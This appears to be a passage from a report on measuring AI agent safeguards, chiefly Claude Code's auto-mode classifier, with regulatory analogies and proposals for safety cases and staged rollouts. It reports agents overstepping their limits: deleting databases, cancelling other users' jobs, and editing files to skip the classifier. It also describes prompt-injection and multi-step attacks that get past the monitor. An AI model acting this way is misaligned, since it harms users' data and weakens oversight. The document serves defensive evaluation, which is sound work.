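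A developer can shorten the left side of the inequality by letting the monitor block actions automatically, though this also stops some legitimate work. It can also lengthen the right side, as Railway did by extending its undo period. A bank could do the same by holding an agent's payment overnight. Neither measure can recover a customer list that an agent has already emailed to a stranger. To prevent this kind of harm, a developer needs evidence that the safeguard works before it gives the agent access to the list.

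## One safeguard measured several ways: Claude Code's permission classifier

Anthropic and outside researchers have tested Claude Code's action classifier on real commands, on planted commands and against hired attackers. The published miss rates range from zero to 81%. The classifier is the main part of auto mode, a setting that replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026.

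### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order. It first applies any rules the user has written to allow, forbid or require approval for particular commands. It then lets through most reads and most edits inside the project, and sends almost everything else to the classifier. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, such as one that approves every Python command.

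The classifier works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the classifier reviews the same information again, writes out its reasoning, and makes the final decision. The classifier doesn't see the results of the agent's commands, so text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. But this also means that if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. A separate program, called a probe, scans what the agent reads and attaches a warning to suspicious text.

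By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data outside the company, running freshly downloaded code, and several dozen other things. A user can lift many of these blocks with a message, but it has to be specific. For example, a message allowing a force-push (overwriting a repository's shared history) must name the branch. A user can also forbid something in conversation, but unlike a written rule, that instruction may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session.

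In the database example, the user asked only for a login fix, so the classifier should block the deletion. The agent then receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic originally ended such runs at that point, but Claude Code now blocks the action and lets the agent continue, so the limit no longer caps the number of attempts in these runs.

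### The first figures

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates on three sets of commands. The intervals are calculated from its percentages and sample sizes.

| Commands | Number | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed | 9% to 30% |
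| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed | 4.4% to 7.3% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it rests on about nine misses. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, this gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%.

The true rate could lie outside even that range. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and choose the classifier's inputs, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new cases.

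In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't asked it to overwrite the repository's history.

The second stage exists because dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 commands the full classifier would wrongly block about 40 and correctly block fewer than one on average. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real overreach, but it would wrongly block about 850 commands, and many developers would probably switch it off.

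Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skip all permission checks and arguably worse for people who review every command carefully. It did not yet have a figure for how carefully people review commands.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Five months later, Anthropic published a comparison of the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic's chart describes as developers, for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier judged the same dangerous commands.

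| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic calls this a controlled experiment but describes no random assignment. The main comparison doesn't need any, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The study also found that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so if the study did not randomise when the dangerous command appeared, some of the decline may come from which testers had reached that point rather than from fatigue.

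These testers approved 86% of commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, which makes the 97% approval rate in production look worse. They had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at stake, so they might have refused more at work. In Yan's permission-policy experiment, people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, but seven of their 18 prompts involved overreach, and vigilance may depend heavily on how often a prompt should be refused.

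Adding a typical reviewer behind the classifier would have helped little, since testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would score 100%. The evidence that the classifier doesn't do this comes from the separate test on ordinary commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. These are also percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as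 often as manual approval sessions, such harm would be slightly more common per session with auto mode.

Customers' logs are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of 26-command sessions would include at least one block even if the agent never did anything wrong. To know how useful the blocks were, Gusto would have to check how many stopped something harmful.

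### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable result. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, tests whether auto mode stops an agent from doing more than a vague request authorizes. In its 128 prompts, a user asks the agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. In one, the user says "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must leave job-dev-4812-s alone.

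The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| | Unsafe actions | Wrongly allowed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

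The agent often failed to find the usual command for a task, so it edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can review and reverse them with version control. That is reasonable for source code but much less so for a file that controls a live system. In the benchmark, such files stood in for the systems themselves. At a real company, editing a project file might not cancel any jobs unless other software applies the file's contents automatically.

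The exemption explains only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, since excluding the file edits lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the tasks, which deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier therefore has to judge consent, which Anthropic had found to be its weak point. The classifier also lacks the command results that might show who owns a job.

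The labels differ too. In Anthropic's set, an action counted as overreach because an employee refused it or somebody flagged it later. Ji and colleagues fixed the permitted targets for each request in advance, and counted an action as unsafe if it touched anything else, however minor the damage. Claude Opus applied these rules to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate on the other three kinds of task was still 64%.

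Ji and colleagues say that the 81% is not comparable with the 17% and does not contradict it. They also ran the same agent with no permission checks, and it completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 in auto mode. With one run per task, that difference could easily be chance. They tested in spring 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current version may do better.

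### Harm that the command does not show

A command can be dangerous even when its wording looks harmless. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each with a harmless task that has the same request and command, so a reviewer who relies on the wording can't tell the two apart.

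With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, shows an AI reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer rejects them. The harm rate fell to 6.9%. Both versions used the same agent and the same reviewing model, so the improvement came from running the command first and reporting its effects. On 682 tasks from another benchmark, SABER, where the danger was more often visible, the harm rate was 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper.

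Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and the agent on a Chinese one, GLM-5.3-Flash, so these are not failure rates for the product Anthropic sells. They also built both Caper and the benchmark on which it did best. The limitation does apply to Anthropic's version, which also decides before the command has run.

### Attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then retested it on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement therefore extended to attacks Anthropic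 had never seen, although nobody had written them to defeat the strengthened version.

Results on prompt injection look much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report published with a new model) describes 129 fixed browser scenarios containing attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran them in Claude Cowork, another of its products, rather than in Claude Code.

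| Model, with extended reasoning | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The drop from 81 scenarios to one is strong evidence that auto mode stops these particular attacks, because the same model faced the same scenarios both times. The test doesn't separate the effects of the probe and the classifier, because auto mode includes both. By the rule of three, a clean result on 129 scenarios is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.3% on similar ones. The same system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, as the adaptive tests of published defences had shown. It describes attackers who refine their methods against the model, which is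 easier than refining them against the model and auto mode together.

A second clean result is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts on each of three recent Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. With every safeguard off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, preferred auto mode to constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results.

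According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, a researcher later defeated auto mode with a multi-step attack. Anthropic does not classify auto mode as a security boundary.

### How the results fit together

The same classifier can miss 11% of dangerous commands in one test and 70% in another if the tests contain different kinds of danger. Suppose it misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands, as in the August study, and 70% of those that depend on an ambiguous permission, as in AmPermBench. If a share s of the dangerous commands is ambiguous, the overall miss rate is:

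0.11 × (1 − s) + 0.70 × s

When about one dangerous command in ten is ambiguous, the result is 17%. This is an illustration rather than an estimate of s, because the published figures come from different versions of the classifier and use different labels. A company whose agents mostly clean up shared systems after vague requests would have a larger s and should expect more misses. The successful attack is consistent with these figures, since its sequence of steps may be absent from every test set.

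| Evidence | Question it answers | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% false positives | How often does auto mode interrupt harmless work? | Whether developers will tolerate it |
| 17% of real overreach missed | How much noticed overreach gets through? | Whether people who skip all checks should switch to it |
| 13.6% against 89% caught | Does it spot obvious danger better than a typical reviewer? | Whether it should replace prompts as the default |
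| 81% missed in AmPermBench | Can it enforce the limits of a vague request? | Whether to rely on it for shared systems, or restrict the agent's access as well |
| 62.7% harm from hidden effects | Can it judge a command whose danger lies in other code? | Whether to run unfamiliar code in a sandbox first |
| 0 of 129 browser scenarios broken | Does it stop known kinds of injection? | Whether to switch it on for browsing |
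| One successful multi-step attack | Can a skilled attacker get past it? | Whether it can be the only barrier around valuable data |

High-stakes production work is the hardest case, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions there themselves. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode for such work and verifies each action by hand. The August study seems to count against this practice, since its testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. But that result may not apply to an engineer reviewing a few commands on a system he knows, because the testers were paid to click through someone else's project. Users also reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its prompts. None of these studies measured expert reviewers with something to lose. Until one does, a company can avoid depending on either a person or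 the classifier by withholding the credentials that would let an agent destroy the production database.

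## Regimes and proposals that combine trials with adversarial testing

Developers have no agreed way to weigh a failure rate against the outcome of an attack when they decide whether to release a safeguard. Regulators of medical devices, cars and banks have a similar problem, because these can fail by accident or under attack. Their rules require security testing alongside other evidence, and since 2021 several people have proposed comparable arrangements for AI.

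### Medical devices

An insulin pump can deliver the wrong dose because of a programming error or because someone has hacked it. In December 2022, the US Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to address hacking. The section (titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must include security information in its application to sell the device, so the FDA can review the security evidence alongside the clinical evidence. However, many devices need no new clinical trial because they resemble older devices.

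The manufacturer must submit a list of every software component and a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including a procedure for handling flaws that outsiders report. It must also have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, a standard Congress did not define numerically. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, manufacturers can patch flaws that pose a controlled risk on a regular cycle but must patch those that pose an uncontrolled risk as soon as possible.

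The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends extensive testing before sale, including vulnerability and penetration tests, according to DLA Piper (2026). The consultancy Johner Institute also lists fuzzing, code analysis and a study of the attack surface. The guidance is non-binding, and Section 524B doesn't mention penetration tests. The manufacturer should report how independent and skilled the penetration testers were, how long they worked and what methods they used, which helps a reviewer judge whether a lack of findings reflects a strong device or a weak test. MDIC, a partnership between government agencies and the device industry, has published a standard method for these tests to raise the baseline for testing across the sector.

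The guidance also treats attacks differently from ordinary faults. Engineers estimate how probable and how severe the harm from an ordinary fault is. The FDA considers past data a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack, so it asks manufacturers to assess how easily somebody could exploit each security flaw.

A 2017 pacemaker update shows how hard it is to compare the risk of a malfunction with the risk of an attack. Researchers had found flaws that could let somebody nearby change the settings of about 465,000 pacemakers in the US, and Abbott, the manufacturer, offered a software update. There were no known attacks on patients. But earlier updates suggested that about 0.003% of the devices would stop working completely during the update, or about 14 if every patient had it. Doctors had to weigh this small, measured risk against the risk of an attack whose probability nobody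 could estimate.

It will be hard to tell whether section 524B has reduced attacks, because recorded attacks that harmed a patient through a device are too rare to compare before and after it took effect, and because hospitals keep old devices for years.

### Cars and banks

Under UN Regulation 155, which the European Union, Japan and other markets apply, an authority first audits the carmaker's cyber security management system, meaning its procedures for assessing threats, testing vehicles and responding to attacks. The certificate lasts up to three years. The carmaker then needs type approval, which is permission to sell a particular design, for each type of vehicle. To get it, the carmaker must identify the threats to that vehicle and test its defences, and the authority or a technical service checks a sample vehicle. After sale, the carmaker must watch for attacks and report to the authority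 at least once a year.

The rule has kept some products off the market. Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan in the EU in 2024, when the rule began to cover all new cars there, because the model's electronics predated the requirements. This is evidence that the authorities enforce the rule, but it doesn't show whether the cars still on sale suffer fewer attacks.

Auditing a process would suit agents, because a certificate for the developer's procedures can stay valid while the model changes. For example, an auditor could ask a cloud provider how its engineers check that an undo period covers every interface through which a customer can delete data. But a company with good procedures can still make a bad classifier or a bad car, which is why the car regulation also requires approval of the vehicle.

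The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, requires the most important ones to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. An outside intelligence firm first studies which criminals or states are likely to attack the company and how they work. A red team then imitates them on the company's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the company knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. Afterwards the red team and the security staff review the attack, the company plans its repairs, and the responsible authority attests that the test followed the rules.

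The attestation certifies that an exercise took place and doesn't guarantee that the bank is secure. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014, and its published summaries describe recurring problems such as weak password practices and poor detection of intruders. The tests evidently find flaws that banks' other controls miss. The summaries can't be used to measure how much safer testing makes a bank, because nobody withholds the test from a comparable group of banks.

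| Regime | What the authority certifies | Attack testing | Duty after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B and FDA guidance | A product, with a plan for maintaining it | Before sale, by testers the manufacturer chooses | Find flaws and release patches |
| UN Regulation 155 | A company's process and each vehicle type | Before approval, with checks on a sample vehicle | Monitor attacks and report every year |
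| DORA | That an exercise took place as required | On live systems, using current intelligence | Repair the flaws and repeat the test |

Testing an agent on live systems could reveal flaws that a copy might not reproduce, such as a forgotten token or an interface without an undo period. But the test could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. To prove that an agent can be made to delete a production database, a tester should plant a worthless record and have the agent delete that instead.

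None of these regimes requires a randomised trial of a security control. They combine attack testing with audits and monitoring, so they are less useful for measuring how much harm a safeguard prevents.

### Clinical trials for cyber defences

Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021), in *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, come closer to a true hybrid. They work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that had tested commercial security tools for the navy, and they noticed that their procedure resembled the early stages of a vaccine trial. Their proposal covers AI tools that detect malicious software or intruders:

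1. Experts examine the design and run small tests to decide whether the tool could work at all.
2. Testers run the tool in a laboratory on many harmful and harmless files, and try well-known attacks on its AI model.
3. The tool faces a realistic mix of threats in a working network or a close imitation of one, with red teams to speed up the test.
4. Customers use the tool under continuous monitoring, and the vendor can recall it if it fails or attackers learn to defeat it.

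The laboratory had experience with the first two phases. In one contest for the navy, testers ran antivirus products on 100,000 files. In another, they launched hundreds of attack campaigns against a network with simulated users. But the team had not yet carried out the real-world pilot, the part of the proposal most like a clinical trial.

That pilot would use honeypots, decoy computers without defences, as the equivalent of a placebo. Researchers would run nearly identical computers with the tool beside them and compare how often attackers compromised each kind. Intruders will probably choose the undefended machines, as in any trial where attackers can move to the control group, and this makes the tool look better than it is. A skilled attacker may also recognise a decoy, whereas patients in a vaccine trial don't know who received the placebo.

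Adding a red team changes what the trial measures. If hired attackers cause most of the break-ins, the difference between the groups indicates how well the tool resists that team, not how many break-ins customers will avoid in an ordinary year. Researchers could measure both by recording the red team's attacks separately.

The design works better for accidents. A developer could randomly give half of its unattended agents a new classifier, leave the others on the current one, and put a decoy database in every project. Deleting a decoy would lose nobody's data, and the deletions would be a fair measure of accidental failure if the agents couldn't tell the decoys from real databases.

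Begoli and colleagues accept that no test can cover every exploit, because nobody has a complete list. They compare their proposal to the vetting of encryption methods, which people rely on without proof that they are unbreakable. They also expect recalls to be difficult, because customers may have long contracts and may not want to give up a tool they have paid for.

### Independent assessors and validated deployment

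Proposals from 2026 deal more with who should judge the evidence and when. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines the June US executive order that set up voluntary government assessments of frontier models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for advanced hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The paper recommends using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, because their contracts restrict other work and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

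The proposal would make it easier to catch a mistake in an assessment, but the assessors would measure how well a model can attack, not how well a safeguard limits an agent. It also contains no trial. It would be useful for safeguards mainly as an example of how to have different people write and mark a test.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence, and lets government bodies check that evidence. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, considers the law a critical first step but thinks California needs stronger organisations for evaluating AI. Without them, a company could report only its best test at little risk to itself.

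Researchers, officials and AI developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 proposed a broader principle called validated deployment, under which the evidence required for release depends on how independently an agent acts, how sensitive its work is and what its tools allow it to do. Developers would build realistic test environments, the companies that use the agent would decide how much freedom to give it, and third parties would check whether it meets the criteria. The proposal treats approval as ongoing, so it also calls for criteria for updating or withdrawing an agent.

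Under this principle, an agent that drafts code for a person to review would need less evidence than one that can delete a production database unattended. In a similar scheme from Amazon's cloud division, an agent starts under mandatory human oversight and automatically loses some autonomy after a security incident. The principle doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or how long adversarial testing should last, so two companies could claim to follow it with very different evidence.

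### A waiting period before internal use

Testing before public release can come too late, because a company may let a new model work on the company's own code for months before any customer sees it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can cause unacceptable harm, and that even storing the weights of a powerful model creates a risk of theft.

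The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed testing period. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear. The requirement would apply to a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a single version early to deal with a particular incident.

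The hash proves that the developer is using the same weights that it filed. It doesn't cover the agent's tools, permissions or classifier. If the developer gives a tested model a new access token, the hash stays the same but the agent can do more damage.

A fixed number of days is also a weak guarantee of effort. Anthropic's public demonstration of its constitutional classifiers produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of attacks. If ten people attacked a similar safeguard for eight hours a day with the same rate of success, they would have a 19% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 10 days, 26% in 14 days and 86% in 90 days. A rule that set a minimum number of hours for skilled attackers would define the test more precisely than one that set only a date.

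Existing practice is closer to a month than to 10 days. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent about three of them on active evaluation.

Later in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and may lengthen it. Amodei mainly wants to keep AI from speeding up its own development too much, so testing time is a side benefit.

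In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because research continues with the previous model during the wait. These figures depend on a forecast of how AI will speed up research, but they suggest that a few weeks of testing would not stop a company's work.

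*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, by the podcaster Patel (2026), goes further and proposes requiring 90 days of public use before a company could use a model to build its successor. Millions of users would try far more situations than a test team could, much as patients do after a drug's approval. But they would also be harmed by whatever the first tests had missed. The proposal makes sense for accidents that can be undone, but much less for an agent that could leak customer lists, since a leak can't be.

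AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that if a company delays only the public release while it keeps developing and using its models internally, outsiders see an older model while the company works with a stronger one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British regulators made offshore operators write them after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The evidence can be a failure rate, a proof or a failed attack, so the format suits agent safeguards.

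A hypothetical company runs 100,000 unattended coding sessions a year and wants to show that its agent will rarely destroy the production database beyond recovery. All figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will attempt the deletion at most 29 times a year | 20 attempts in last year's 100,000 sessions | A new model or a different kind of work |
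| The classifier will miss at most 7% of the attempts | 30 misses in a test on 600 realistic commands | Requests more ambiguous than those in the test |
| At most 1% of restorations will fail | 300 staged deletions, all restored | A fault that destroys the database and its backups together |
| A hijacked agent cannot reach the backups | A check of the token's permissions, and a hired team that knew the design and failed in four weeks | A flaw the team missed, or a later change to the permissions |

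The first three claims concern accidents. Their limits are each calculated at 95% confidence, and together they give:

29 × 0.07 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02 permanent losses a year

That is about one loss in 50 years. The chance that all three limits are correct is at least 85%, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong.

The multiplication also assumes that the failures are unrelated. If one command deletes both the database and its backups, as Crane feared had happened at PocketOS, the third figure becomes 100%, and the company should expect up to two permanent losses a year. Writing the argument out puts the assumption on its own line, where a reviewer can more easily find such a weakness.

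The fourth claim doesn't include a rate. The figure of 0.02 doesn't cover attacks, so the hired team's failure doesn't lower it. A company claiming safety against both accidents and attacks would have to defend the two parts separately, and a successful attack on the backups would refute the fourth claim however good the accident figures were.

A safety case can also reduce retesting. A new agent model would invalidate the first two rows of evidence, but the 300 restorations would still count if nobody had changed the backup system.

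### A staged release

Nobody has published a full trial of this kind for an agent safeguard, but the existing proposals describe most of its parts. The company in the example could release a new classifier in four steps.

First, hired attackers who know how the classifier works try to get past it, as in the adaptive evaluation protocol. The company sets their hours and the harmful goals in advance. If they succeed, the company repairs the classifier and has a different team attack it, because the first team may keep looking near the flaw it found.

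Next, the company gives the new classifier to a random 5% of its customers. The others keep the current one, so nobody loses protection they already had. The company counts unwanted deletions, useful actions blocked and how often users switch the classifier off.

The company then monitors both groups under rules it wrote before the rollout. Suppose the current classifier lets through two unwanted deletions per 10,000 sessions, all of them reversible. The company could pause the rollout if the new group has six or more unwanted deletions in its first 10,000 sessions, or 15 or more in its first 40,000. If the new classifier were as good as the old one, each check would have a 1.7% chance of triggering a needless pause. If it let through three times as many deletions, the first check would have a 55% chance of triggering a pause and the second a 98% chance.

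One confirmed prompt injection that reliably gets past the new classifier should stop the rollout, because an attacker can repeat it against every customer. A rule that waits for a sixth case before stopping makes sense only when the cases are independent accidents.

Finally, the company would retest after each change. For a new agent model, it would rerun the stored commands, collect the new model's own mistakes and let attackers try again. For a new access token, it would check the token's permissions and test whether the agent can reach anything it couldn't before.

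| Step | Part that has a source | Part that is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial test | Begoli and colleagues propose red teams, and the FDA recommends penetration tests before sale | A second team after each repair |
| Limited randomised rollout | Begoli and colleagues propose a limited pilot with a comparison group | Random assignment of customers to the old or new classifier |
| Monitoring with stopping rules | Anthropic has outlined a release under substantial monitoring, and medical trials set stopping rules in advance | The numerical limits and the separate rule for attacks |
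| Retest after each change | Anthropic would repeat its tests after going back to retrain a model that showed warning signs | Matching the retest to what has changed |

Anthropic's outline is about misaligned models, so applying it to a permission classifier is a further inference. In it, researchers who find a warning sign return to an earlier point in the model's training and try again. If they repeat this until the signs disappear, they may also learn how to pass their own tests, so they should keep some of the tests out of the training process.

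### Cost, speed and independence

The full procedure would be expensive to repeat. If a company changed its agent's model every month and put each version through a 12-week attack like DORA's, it would need about three red teams working continuously. The company would also replace each version before its test ended.

The obvious compromise is to run automated attacks and stored commands after every update and to hire a full team only after large changes. annawang would define a large change as a substantial gain in capability, which is reasonable for a rule about whole models. But a safeguard can also fail because an equally capable new model behaves differently, for example by writing scripts where the old one used ordinary commands. Changes in behaviour or permissions would therefore be better triggers for hiring a full team to test a safeguard than capability alone.

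Adding independent assessors also takes time. The Federation of American Scientists considers the delay manageable because its proposed research centres already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. A small company that sells a coding agent has none of these. It could buy a classifier that an assessor had already tested and pay only for a test of its own tools and tokens, but the classifier and the agent would then not be fully tested together.

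Independence can conflict with access. IBM's testers had source code and a diagram of the system, which an outsider would have lacked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants evaluators embedded in AI companies with access like that of employees. They would see more than an outside auditor could, but they might come to share the company's assumptions or worry about losing their access. DORA lets some banks use their own testers, but partly addresses this problem by requiring an external team for every third test and outside threat intelligence for every test.

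A testing requirement can also lead manufacturers to aim for compliance instead of looking for flaws. A manufacturer that needs a penetration test report for its application has a reason to hire testers who finish on time and find little. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people who prepared it had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying. A regulator could make such failures less likely by paying a second team to refute each safety case, with a bonus for every claim it disproves.
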